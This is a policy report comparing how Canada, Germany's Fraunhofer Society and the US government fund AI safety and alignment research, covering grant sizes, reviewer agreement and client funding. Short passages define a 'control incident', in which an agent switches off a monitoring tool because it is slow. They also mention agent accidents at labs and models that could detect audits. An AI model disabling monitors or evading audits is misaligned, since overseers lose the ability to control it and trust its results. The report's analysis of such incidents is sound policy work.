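The four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project each get C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, puts the total commitment at C$1 million. The first year uses C$660,000, so the remaining C$340,000 would fund a second year for only two of the projects at the same rate.

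| Programme | Size of grant | Length | Who chooses the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, Canada | C$100,000 | 1 year | Researchers |
| Alignment Project, Canadian grants | C$165,000 | 1 year, perhaps 2 | Researchers, within AISI's two questions |
| Alignment Project, all grants | About C$91,000 to C$1.8 million | Usually 6 to 24 months | Researchers, within AISI's two questions |
| National Research Council projects | Not in the government's announcement | Not in the announcement | Government |

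The ten Catalyst Grants fund a wide range of projects, including a tool for detecting foreign disinformation, work on privacy in image generators, and a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories. Perhaps three are clearly alignment research: Bengio's work on finding the hidden reasons behind a model's answers, Gillian Hadfield's use of debate to improve AI systems' reasoning about norms, and Sheila McIlraith's attempt to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules for AI agents.

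All four Canadian grants in the Alignment Project are closer to alignment than CIFAR's Catalyst Grants are. Canadian researchers, partly from the same community, produced more alignment proposals when the funder asked for them. The breadth of the Catalyst Grants was partly intentional, since CIFAR's remit also includes bias and disinformation. But a government that wants alignment research cannot expect much of it from a general call for AI safety projects.

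In one of the four projects, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta studies failures so rare that ordinary testing will probably miss them. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. If the public uses the model 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

Statisticians in other fields often estimate how frequently rare events occur by testing the riskiest cases more heavily and then correcting for how uncommon those cases are. If one in 10,000 requests is of a certain kind, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those, then such requests alone cause one failure per million uses. A tester can estimate the 1 per cent failure rate from a few thousand trials. With language models, it is hard to know which requests are risky and how often people will make them. Jiang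 wants to apply standard statistical tools of this general type, which developers rarely use on language models. A good method would be foundational work that regulators could soon use.

Davidson highlights mostly deployable work from CIFAR's first year. The Vector Institute in Toronto assessed the reliability of 11 leading models, Mila in Montreal is developing safeguards for people who use companion chatbots, and the team behind the disinformation tool plans to give it to civil society groups. The government's announcement gives no comparable list for the National Research Council. CIFAR names each recipient, amount and purpose, which makes its stream much easier for outsiders to judge.

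The council's stream may suit urgent questions better. A department that needs to know within weeks whether it can trust an AI agent with tax records cannot wait for a professor to become interested in the question. But the council is less likely to study a problem that no department has noticed. Having both streams makes sense if the government also publishes the results of the directed projects.

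### What C$100,000 can pay for

CIFAR intends each Catalyst Grant to support up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year. Canada's 2024 federal budget set the value of national postdoctoral fellowships at C$70,000 a year. At that rate, paying one researcher would leave C$30,000 of the grant for benefits, travel and computing, and paying two would cost more than the grant.

Experiments on language models are also expensive. Baig and colleagues collected proposals for four-month safety projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each project was designed for one or two people, with a computing budget of up to US$15,000 a month.

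| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One postdoctoral researcher for a year, before benefits | C$70,000 |
| Computing for four months at the Anthropic programme's limit | C$82,000 |
| Computing for a year at the same limit | C$245,000 |

A Catalyst Grant would pay for about five months of computing at that limit, with nothing left for salaries, though a theorist may need little more than an ordinary laptop and a subscription to a good model. Many recipients also hold other funding as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so the grant can extend an existing programme, but it would be a poor way to start a new experimental group.

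The length of the grant may be a bigger constraint than its size. Universities often take months to recruit someone, and a good candidate may turn down a job that lasts only a year. Applicants to the Alignment Project raised recruitment as a concern when AISI asked them to start within about two weeks of signing. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans.

For the same C$1 million, CIFAR could have funded ten one-year projects or about three two-year teams, each with two researchers and some computing. The ten grants reach more people and ideas, but they also favour work that a professor can finish quickly, which is strange for a stream meant to follow researchers' own curiosity.

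### How well experts can pick proposals

Whether a few large grants are better than many small ones depends partly on how well reviewers can recognise a good idea. The *TASTE* study by Baig and colleagues provides some of the only direct evidence on this for AI safety, because they had to measure how much human experts agree before they could test AI models as judges.

They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

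Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. The team then required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate human agreement with the expert labels at 77 per cent, based on the 85 pairs they could check. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

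The 77 per cent figure therefore describes easy cases. A board choosing 60 projects from a shortlist of 101 can quickly agree on the best and the worst, and spends most of its time on those in the middle, for which the 53 per cent figure is probably a better guide.

That figure is less discouraging than it looks. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two reviewers each pick it 62 per cent of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

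0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53

Reviewers can thus be moderately good judges and still agree at a rate close to chance. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of five such reviewers would pick the better proposal 72 per cent of the time. The calculation fails if reviewers share a mistaken belief, because they will then all make the same error. This is a danger in a small field where many people trained in the same few programmes, and it supports AISI's decision to look for neglected topics and applicants from other disciplines.

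Some of the disagreement would be easy to fix. In 17 per cent of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent a researcher did not know about earlier work. Other causes were harder to remove, partly because more discussion will not settle whether a technique works on future models. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers expected different results from the experiment, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

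The study has limits as a guide to public grants. A model wrote the proposals, so reviewers could not consider the team's record, which AISI takes into account. All the proposals were for experiments, so the results do not show whether safety researchers can judge a project in economic theory. The reviewers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this kind of set-up gave people or models enough to form a considered opinion. AISI's reviewers may have had even less time per application in the first stage.

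The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60 per cent of the time overall and 69 per cent of the time when the two proposals answered different research questions, which is closer to a funder's task. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

Agreement on a proposal also doesn't show that it would succeed, and nobody in the study carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. AISI is well placed to find out because it has 60 funded projects and 41 that were shortlisted but not funded. Some of the 41 teams will have found money elsewhere. In 2028 AISI could ask independent experts to judge the results from both groups without knowing which projects it had funded. If the rejected projects did about as well, AISI could choose among middling proposals by lottery and save its reviewers several weeks of work.

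## The Fraunhofer Society: applied research paid for partly by clients

Paying clients help decide which research gets funded at the Fraunhofer Society, whereas the Alignment Project and CIFAR rely on reviewers. The society is a German non-profit founded in 1949 and named after Joseph von Fraunhofer, a Munich researcher, inventor and entrepreneur. It has more than 30,000 employees at 74 institutes and research units in Germany. Each institute covers an area of technology, such as lasers, ceramics or IT security, and its director is also a professor at a partner university.

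Klingner and Behlau, two Fraunhofer managers, describe how the society works in *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry* (2012). Directors mostly set their own research agendas, because headquarters assumes they know their clients and science best. Every two to four years, headquarters also picks priorities for the whole society. One criterion is whether the results are likely to succeed in the market, which would rule out most of the theory that AISI funds.

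### Where the money comes from

The federal government and the German states provide at most a third of the Fraunhofer Society's budget as base funding, in a ratio of 90 to 10. The institutes have to win the rest through contracts with companies and competitions for public research projects. Fraunhofer's *Finances* puts total spending in 2025 at €3.6 billion, of which €3.2 billion went on what the society calls contract research.

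| Source of the contract research budget, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts with companies | €768 million |
| Licence fees from companies | €198 million |
| Public projects, including some money from foundations and universities | €1,254 million |
| Base funding (roughly what remains) | About €1 billion |

The name "contract research" is misleading because the category includes Fraunhofer's base funding. Companies pay for a little under a third of this research, and most of the rest is public money. Ministries that want particular problems solved are as important to Fraunhofer as corporate clients such as carmakers.

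Client fees alone could not fund the society. Klingner and Behlau explain that an institute needs three to five years of preparatory research before it has anything to sell. A company can recover such costs through product sales, but Fraunhofer charges clients roughly what their project costs and may not sell products in bulk for profit. A comparison with similar organisations in the Netherlands, Finland and Austria suggested that more than half the budget has to come from public sources.

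### How clients raise an institute's base funding

Headquarters shares out most of the base funding by a formula that rewards institutes for finding clients. In the version that Klingner and Behlau give, an institute's share is the sum of four parts:

- a fixed €0.6 million;
- 12 per cent of the institute's budget;
- 10 or 40 per cent of its revenue from industry;
- 15 per cent of its revenue from the European Union.

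The 40 per cent rate seems to apply when industry supplies between 25 and 55 per cent of the budget. Klingner and Behlau do not say whether an institute in that range gets 40 per cent of all its industry revenue or only of the part above 25 per cent of its budget. The table shows both calculations for two invented institutes, each with a budget of €20 million and €1 million from the EU.

| € million | Many clients | Few clients |
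|---|---|---|
| Revenue from industry | 8 | 2 |
| Fixed amount | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 12 per cent of budget | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Reward for industry revenue | 1.7 or 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward for EU revenue | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Base funding from the formula** | **4.85 or 6.35** | **3.35** |
| Still to find elsewhere | 6.15 or 4.65 | 13.65 |

The institute with many clients earns €6 million more from industry and gets at least €1.5 million more base funding. The €1.5 million figure seems more likely than a higher one, because if the higher rate covered all industry revenue, an institute of this size would gain €1.5 million as soon as it crossed the 25 per cent mark and lose €3.3 million as soon as it passed 55 per cent.

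The institute with few clients can survive, but has to win almost €14 million from public projects and internal competitions. If it overspends, headquarters deducts the excess from next year's base funding. An institute that cannot balance its budget has to shrink, and headquarters may ask managers from other institutes to take over some of the institute's decisions.

The formula distributed 65 per cent of the base funding. Another 15 per cent went to internal competitions, which deliberately included high-risk topics, and the rest paid for equipment and for projects that the executive board chose. In 2011 the base funding was about €424 million, so the competitions received about €64 million. A Fraunhofer researcher whose idea no client wants would probably have the best chance of funding in these competitions.

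### How the rule arose

For its first two decades the Fraunhofer Society was small and had a poor reputation. Other research organisations saw it as a competitor, and in the mid-1950s the federal government excluded it from research funding. Officials called it a *Lumpensammler*, a rag-and-bone man, because it seemed to pick up whatever institutes and contracts came its way. *Forschungspolitik als Ordnungspolitik* (Hohn 1989) reconstructs this history partly from interviews with the officials involved.

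The state of Baden-Württemberg encouraged Fraunhofer to do research for industry, but the society needed research of its own to build up expertise that companies would buy, and it needed income from companies to pay for that research. Money from the defence ministry solved this problem. In 1969, almost DM 40 million of the society's DM 60.4 million budget came from defence research and only DM 11 million from contract research.

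The federal government began giving Fraunhofer base funding in 1968 but set a new amount each year. If the society earned more from contracts, the finance minister might cut its grant, so headquarters had a reason to limit contract research.

A research ministry founded in 1973 changed this. In a cabinet paper that October, it proposed linking base funding to success, and from 1975 it matched each mark the society earned from contracts with a mark of base funding. The 2012 formula for individual institutes was much less generous, at no more than 40 cents for each euro from industry.

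The ministry intended the rule both to encourage Fraunhofer to find clients and to stop the society's own research from turning into pure basic research. A government that copied the rule for alignment would therefore be adopting one designed partly to limit foundational work.

Contract research revenue rose from DM 64 million in the mid-1970s to DM 251 million in the mid-1980s. The ministry had also replaced nearly all of the society's board and senate in 1973 and 1974 and hired a president from the research management of a large company. Hohn concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the rule from that of the new leadership. Contract research had also begun to grow before the reform, with the help of the defence money. A new alignment institute would have no such support, and would need several years of funding before anyone could fairly judge it by its contract revenue.

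### What companies gained

*Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study of Fraunhofer's clients. It combines Fraunhofer's confidential project records with the German part of a European survey of companies' innovation and performance. The records covered contracts with German firms from 1997 to 2014, according to a summary of an earlier version of the paper, published on the economics site VoxEU.

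Simply comparing clients with other firms would be misleading, because a firm that is already doing well can more easily afford to commission research. Economists often solve this problem with an instrument, something that affects whether a firm signs a contract but does not otherwise affect its growth. A lottery for research vouchers would be ideal. Comin and colleagues had no lottery, so they used the economist Arthur Lewbel's method of constructing an instrument from the data.

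Suppose the known characteristic is a firm's size. The method first predicts how much each firm spends on contracts, and records the error in each prediction. It then relies on the errors being more widely spread for some firms than for others, for instance because large firms' spending is harder to predict. The instrument for each firm is:

(size − average size) × prediction error

This method works only if hidden causes, such as good management, link contracts and growth about equally strongly in small and large firms. If good management affects both more in large firms, the estimate is still biased. The assumption is hard to check, so the method provides weaker evidence than a lottery would.

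Comin and colleagues found that a 1 per cent increase in the size of a firm's contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects added up to 18 per cent more sales and 12 per cent higher productivity. The short-run estimates were similar in the earlier version, at 1.4 and 0.7 points.

The estimated short-run effect is implausibly large. It implies that a firm with a €100,000 contract could raise its growth by more than a percentage point by spending another €1,000. The result is therefore better evidence that contracts help firms than of how much they help.

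The study also found that projects to create new technology helped firms more than projects to put existing technology into use. Firms that repeatedly worked with Fraunhofer also gained more. If the same holds for AI safety, an institute would do more for its clients by inventing better tests than by running standard ones. However, the study measured sales and productivity, and a company can sell more of a product without making it safer. A government can therefore learn little from these gains about what the public would get from client-funded alignment research.

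One of the four economists, Torben Schubert, also worked at a Fraunhofer institute, according to the affiliations in Comin, Licht and colleagues (2018). This probably helped the team get confidential data, but it also gave one member an interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot easily rerun the analysis. Schubert also co-wrote *Understanding the macroeconomic Effects of public Research* (Grant, Figus and Schubert, 2022), which estimates that Fraunhofer adds 1.6 per cent to German GDP.

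In *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany*, Beise and Stahl (1998) used survey answers from about 2,300 manufacturing firms. The firms reported whether they had recently introduced any innovation that, without recent public research, they could not have developed or would have developed at least a year later. Just under 9 per cent of innovating firms had done so. In industries that spend heavily on research, the share was about 16 per cent.

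The survey then asked these firms which institutions had helped most. Altogether, 129 of them named 120 different institutions, most often Fraunhofer. Only one firm named an institute of the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research outside universities.

Beise and Stahl warn that the list is not a ranking. They counted all of Fraunhofer's institutes as one institution, which helped it reach the top, and few firms answered this part of the survey. The question also covered only recent research, while basic research can take decades to affect products. The survey is still useful because companies had no obvious reason to flatter Fraunhofer. It supports the view that having clients keeps an institute's work close to what companies can use.

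### Checking AI in products

Much of Fraunhofer's work on AI safety concerns AI inside a particular product or service. Researchers at IAIS, its institute for intelligent analysis and information systems near Bonn, have developed a method for assessing such systems. Maximilian Poretschkin and colleagues published it in German in 2021 and in English in 2023 as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The method came out of a project with Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and its standards body, DIN. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for the project.

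The guideline covers six subjects: fairness, human autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the people responsible for a system judge how much harm it could do. If the risk is more than low, they set targets, record what they have done to meet them, and argue that these measures are enough.

A bank that wants a model to help decide who gets a loan faces a high risk of treating applicants unfairly, so it might set a limit on how far error rates may differ between men and women. It would document where the training data came from, test the model against the limit, and plan how to check it again once customers are using it. An auditor could later follow the same steps and ask for the evidence behind each one. If making the model fairer had made it less reliable, the bank would have to explain why the trade-off was acceptable.

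IAIS turns general principles into a procedure that developers apply while they build a system and auditors use to check the developers' work. In 2024 it adapted the procedure in *Developing Trustworthy AI Applications with Foundation Models*, because many companies now build their products on large general models that they did not train.

Fraunhofer also develops practical tools through joint projects. The OECD's *The Fraunhofer Institute* (2026) describes ESPRI, a project in the neighbouring field of IT security. Between 2020 and 2022, the production technology institute in Aachen and its partners developed software for small manufacturers. The software monitors the flow of data inside a firm and identifies suitable security measures. The federal government paid for the project, and industrial partners took part.

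All of this work is deployable and can be highly relevant. A bank that finds a problem with its loan model before launch can still fix it, so the finding would score 2 on the scale used here. Rigour depends on the tests the bank chooses. A company could complete every step of the guideline with weak tests and still have excellent records. Navaie's scoring scale had the same weakness.

Some of this work overlaps with alignment research, since both check whether a system does what its developers intend. They differ mainly in the kind of failure they look for. A loan model has a narrow task and cannot detect an audit, unlike the frontier models in AISI's sabotage test. The Fraunhofer method could include such a test among its measures, but researchers would first have to develop it.

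### Selling alignment research to AI developers

The obvious clients for alignment research are the companies that build frontier models. They need the research and can pay for it, and they could give an institute access to their models as part of a contract. A developer that pays for a test before release also has some reason to want an honest answer, because a flaw may cost it more after launch.

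The leading AI developers would be unusual clients for Fraunhofer. Manufacturers supplied 48 per cent of Fraunhofer's industry revenue in 2025, and small and medium-sized firms make up about 65 per cent of its commercial clients, according to the OECD. The society earned only €40 million in the United States, where most of these developers are based. They also have their own alignment teams, so they have less reason to buy research, though they might buy an outside opinion to reassure customers.

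Laws could create more demand. Developers will have to pay for yearly outside audits when Illinois begins to require them in 2028. But Klingner and Behlau warn against relying on this kind of income. They argue that an institute can earn money quickly from testing, certification and consulting, but that it then loses touch with science and competes with private firms. The finding that companies gain more from new technology than from existing technology supports their warning.

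An alignment institute would also have few potential clients, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Fraunhofer tries not to depend on a few companies for much of its contract work, which is possible when thousands of manufacturers might need a better laser. Suppose the institute with many clients in the earlier example did alignment research and earned its €8 million in equal parts from three developers. If one of them left, the institute would lose €2.7 million in contracts and about €1.1 million in base funding, because the formula ties part of that funding to contract revenue. The total loss would be almost a fifth of its budget.

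A director in that position would hesitate to publish a report that embarrassed a client. AISI depends on developers mainly for access, but an institute that sold them research would also depend on them for money. The Fraunhofer formula would increase the pressure, because losing contracts would also reduce the institute's public base funding.

The contract could also limit what outsiders learn. It fixes the results and the price in advance, and negotiations over who owns the findings are often difficult. Klingner and Behlau consider it essential that Fraunhofer can reuse what it learns in later projects. An alignment institute would also need rights such as being able to publish serious safety problems even if the client objects. Some developers would refuse to sign, though their refusal would be informative.

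Several hundred Fraunhofer scientists leave for industry each year, and the society counts this as a success because they take their knowledge with them and may later become clients. But researchers at an institute that assesses AI companies might assess too leniently a company they hoped to work for.

These risks may be worth accepting, because a client's contract can give a researcher much closer access to a system than a university grant would, and some problems come to light only when someone works inside a company. The institute could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning paid research and public assessments to different people. It could also cap the share of its income from any one company. With a cap of 5 per cent, the three developers could supply at most €3 million of a €20 million budget, and the institute would need other clients.

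### Insurers, hospitals, banks and regulators

Those other clients could be organisations that use AI or that pay when it goes wrong. An insurer that covers a company's AI agents wants to know how often they exceed their instructions. A hospital needs to know whether an assistant's advice changes when a patient describes the same symptoms differently. A bank may want proof that an agent will not move money without permission. All three lose if a test is too lenient, so they have less reason than a developer to want favourable results.

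Organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, far outnumber its developers, so if one hospital disliked a report, the institute could work for another. Their questions would lead researchers to study failures that matter in daily use, which a developer's own team might treat as less urgent than the next model release.

They have two weaknesses as clients. The first is that they can offer researchers only limited access. A hospital can usually let researchers test the product it has bought, but it cannot give them the weights or an unreleased version. An insurer could make access a condition of cover, but this would work only if the developer or its customers needed the insurance badly enough.

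The other weakness is that safety findings are hard to sell to a single buyer. If one insurer pays €2 million to learn that a widely used model is unreliable, its competitors benefit as soon as the news gets out. The insurer has a reason to keep the result secret or to wait for someone else to pay. Ten insurers could instead pay €200,000 each and agree to publish the result.

The OECD reports that in 2018 only 4 per cent of small German manufacturers commissioned research from Fraunhofer directly, while 10 per cent took part in publicly funded joint projects with it. Public money made joining easier for firms that would not have commissioned research alone. Publicly funded joint projects might also work for a group of hospitals.

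Regulators have the strongest reason to want independent evidence, and they can sometimes demand access that a private client could only request. But the Fraunhofer formula would give an institute little reason to work for them. A €1 million contract from an AI developer could bring up to €400,000 in extra base funding. The same contract from a national regulator would presumably count as public revenue and bring no extra base funding, except through any effect on the size of the institute's budget.

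A government could correct this by changing the formula to match income from regulators, hospitals and insurers, but pay no bonus for income from companies whose models the institute assesses. The institute could still take developers' contracts when they were scientifically useful, but it would have no financial reason to prefer them.

### Work that no client wants

Even with better clients, some alignment research would have no buyer. No hospital would commission a proof about debate between AI systems, and no insurer would pay for a theory of how training produces misaligned aims. Hospitals and insurers might benefit from the results in ten years, but so would everyone else.

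Fraunhofer's base funding exists partly for such work. The society describes it as money for research that will become useful to industry and society within five to ten years, and the government doesn't restrict the subject. In practice, an institute has good reasons to spend it on preparing for future contracts. Hohn recounts that Fraunhofer set up an institute for high-voltage electron microscopy in 1971, at the research ministry's suggestion, and closed it in 1972 because it needed a lot of capital and industry was unlikely to be interested. The new funding rule, introduced later, made clients even more important.

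Working conditions also favour short projects. New researchers usually start on contracts of three to five years. Doctoral students at Fraunhofer have to put client projects, funding applications and trade fairs ahead of their theses, so they generally take longer to finish than those at universities. Employers value this experience, but a difficult proof needs long uninterrupted periods of work.

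Germany relies on other organisations, such as the Max Planck Society, for this kind of research. Max Planck gets most of its money from base grants, and in the 1990s it received less than 1 per cent of its budget from industry, according to Beise and Stahl. In 2020 its base funding was €1,818 million, about twice Fraunhofer's €885 million, according to a table in the research ministry's *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder (institutionelle Förderung)*. Max Planck directors do not have to find clients, and can work for years on a question that interests no company.

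This freedom would suit foundational alignment research and protect researchers who want to publish awkward findings about an AI company. The drawback is that the results don't have to be useful to anyone outside science. Beise and Stahl note that the Max Planck Society encourages the use of its research but has not considered such use when evaluating its institutes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team regretted a similar gap in its work on sparse autoencoders.

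The German government settled this division of labour in the 1970s, with Max Planck responsible for basic research and Fraunhofer for applied research. Stokes would have objected, because research such as Pasteur's is both basic and applied. The division also has a practical drawback for alignment. Somebody who tests real agents may find a failure that no theory predicts, and theorists at a separate institute might hear about it late. But a country that copied only Fraunhofer would lack an organisation to do the research that clients will not pay for.

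Fraunhofer already makes an exception for some security research. Two of its institutes run ATHENE, the national centre for applied cybersecurity research, with three universities in and around Darmstadt and Frankfurt. ATHENE combines computer science with law, economics, psychology and ethics, and studies how to protect IT systems and critical infrastructure. The federal government pays 70% of its costs and the state of Hesse pays 30%. Fraunhofer reports ATHENE's 2025 budget of €26 million separately from contract research, as long-term funding outside the regular base grant.

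An alignment centre on the same terms could study a problem without first winning clients, and it could still use Fraunhofer's industry contacts to try out its tests. Germany is also setting up a state AI security institute, which could do the assessments of frontier models that a centre with industrial partners should avoid.

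## The United States: a federal centre and proposals for a national laboratory

AISI's American counterpart has had three names since the Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in October 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards, so it is a central laboratory like AISI. One detailed proposal would make the centre several times larger, and another would add a national laboratory run by an outside organisation. Since June 2026 the government has also had a university programme called AI Forge.

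### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with AISI, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly escaped large cuts. Five days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety".

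The centre's daily work changed little. It still tested models, signed voluntary agreements with companies and wrote technical guidance, and FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same". But Lutnick's list of tasks, part of which SSTI published at the time, gave this work a more commercial and national purpose. The centre became the AI industry's main point of contact in government.

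The centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but federal agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for what they used to call AI. NASA cites the order in an updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), and NIST now titles its general AI page *Super intelligence*.

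NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the rivals' models. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

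The page mentions hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. This leaves a gap for alignment research, because an American model could also have aims that its developer did not intend. The same methods might detect both, so the centre's staff could probably do some alignment research without calling it that.

In May 2026, NIST separately removed "safety" from the name of the centre's consortium of outside organisations. The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). NIST said the group would "continue some of its previous work", The National (2026) reported.

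### What the centre does, and with what powers

The centre has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Including earlier agreements, it has reached agreements with five large developers.

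The US centre has a much more powerful government behind it than Britain's AISI does. An American company that refuses to give the centre a model still has to consider how the White House might react. In June the White House restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and it later asked companies to keep new models from British testers. AISI has no comparable support when it deals with American companies.

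In October 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards. This body might use the centre's methods, and it might also give companies a friendlier place to take their results.

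NIST's page lists neither a budget nor a staff count. The most recent public figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation, which put the budget at $10 million a year in mid-2025. That is roughly an eighth of the annual funding AISI has reported.

The centre has nevertheless published a good deal. NIST's list of its work includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese open-weight models that AISI also tested, so each institute could rerun the other's tests. Another publication recommends that testers state the statistical model they use to analyse results. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed could have benefited from this advice.

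Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, the centre's tests inform decisions about which AI systems the government uses. A test whose results arrive before the purchase could score 2 for relevance. The centre's latest draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers measuring how much better people do a task with AI than without it. It is open for comment until February 2027.

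The publication most closely related to alignment came out in October 2026, after accidents with AI agents at AISI and several companies. The centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices and defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight.

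If an agent that has to speed up a program switches off a monitoring tool because the tool is slow, that could be a control incident. If it switches off the tool because an attacker hid an instruction in a file, that is an ordinary security breach. The definition separates failures caused by the agent from those caused by an adversary, which is close to the distinction between alignment and security.

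The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, strengthening containment before restarting, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. In July, AISI had failed to monitor agents for unexpected activity, but it strengthened containment before it resumed testing. Lutnick's emphasis on demonstrable risks kept this subject off the agenda only briefly, because agents had shown the risk was real by the summer of 2026.

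### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

The federal government often pays for a laboratory without employing its scientists. In a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), an agency sponsors the work and a university, non-profit or company runs the laboratory under a long-term agreement. For example, NASA sponsors the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the California Institute of Technology manages it. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars and assigned the laboratory to build and operate it.

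The scientists work for the operator, so civil service hiring rules and pay scales do not apply to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* explains why this matters in AI. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of nearly all government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. Some also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

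A laboratory free from pay scales still needs the money to pay its staff. The Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per person for salaries, buildings and everything else. If an AI laboratory with the same budget needed $500,000 per person, including computing, it could employ only about 260 people.

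The Federation expects research freedom to make up for some of the difference in pay. It points out that many senior industry researchers have been seeking university jobs at far lower salaries to choose their own problems and publish. AISI's recruitment suggests that this can work, though AISI used special arrangements to do it. Those arrangements were inside the civil service, so a contractor is not the only option.

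Federal rules allow an agency to create an FFRDC only under certain conditions:

- no existing organisation can meet the need effectively;
- the government has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work;
- funding will be reasonably steady;
- the operator is autonomous, or a separate unit of its parent organisation, and works in the public interest without conflicts of interest.

The sponsor and the operator can sign renewable agreements of up to five years. This gives researchers some protection from a new minister's priorities, though Congress still has to provide the money. The Federation also records complaints about existing FFRDCs, including expanding missions, too little scrutiny when agencies renew contracts, and micromanagement by the Department of Energy.

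### A new laboratory or a larger centre

The Federation's National AI Laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) for the Commerce Department, in one of two sizes. The smaller would have dozens of researchers and support staff, and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the larger to the Software Engineering Institute. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, slightly longer than the 16 months in which the federal centre changed its name twice. One for cybersecurity, which NIST sponsors and the non-profit MITRE runs, took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014.

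A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would build on the existing centre to create CAISI+. A fellow in the federation's policy programme wrote it.

| | Existing centre | CAISI+ | Smaller national laboratory | Full national laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $10 million in mid-2025 | $67–155 million | A few tens of millions | About $130 million, if like the Software Engineering Institute |
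| Set-up cost | None | $155–275 million | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Staff | Not on its official page | 80–150 technical staff | Dozens | About 700, on the same comparison |
| Employer | Government | Government, with special hiring powers | Outside operator | Outside operator |
| Time to set up | Already running | At least 18 months for full capacity | About 18 months | About 18 months |

If the low budget figure for CAISI+ is paired with the low staffing figure, and the high with the high, it would spend between $840,000 and $1 million a year per technical employee. The Software Engineering Institute's average is far lower, partly because CAISI+ would have its own secure computers. CAISI+ would need only about 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train one large model in 2024. But its building would have to keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services, because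 researchers would hold copies of companies' model weights there.

The Federation warns that hosting weights at the centre without such a facility would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. The centre could instead send its staff to work inside the companies, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to independent evaluators. That would be cheaper and quicker, but the companies would decide whom to admit.

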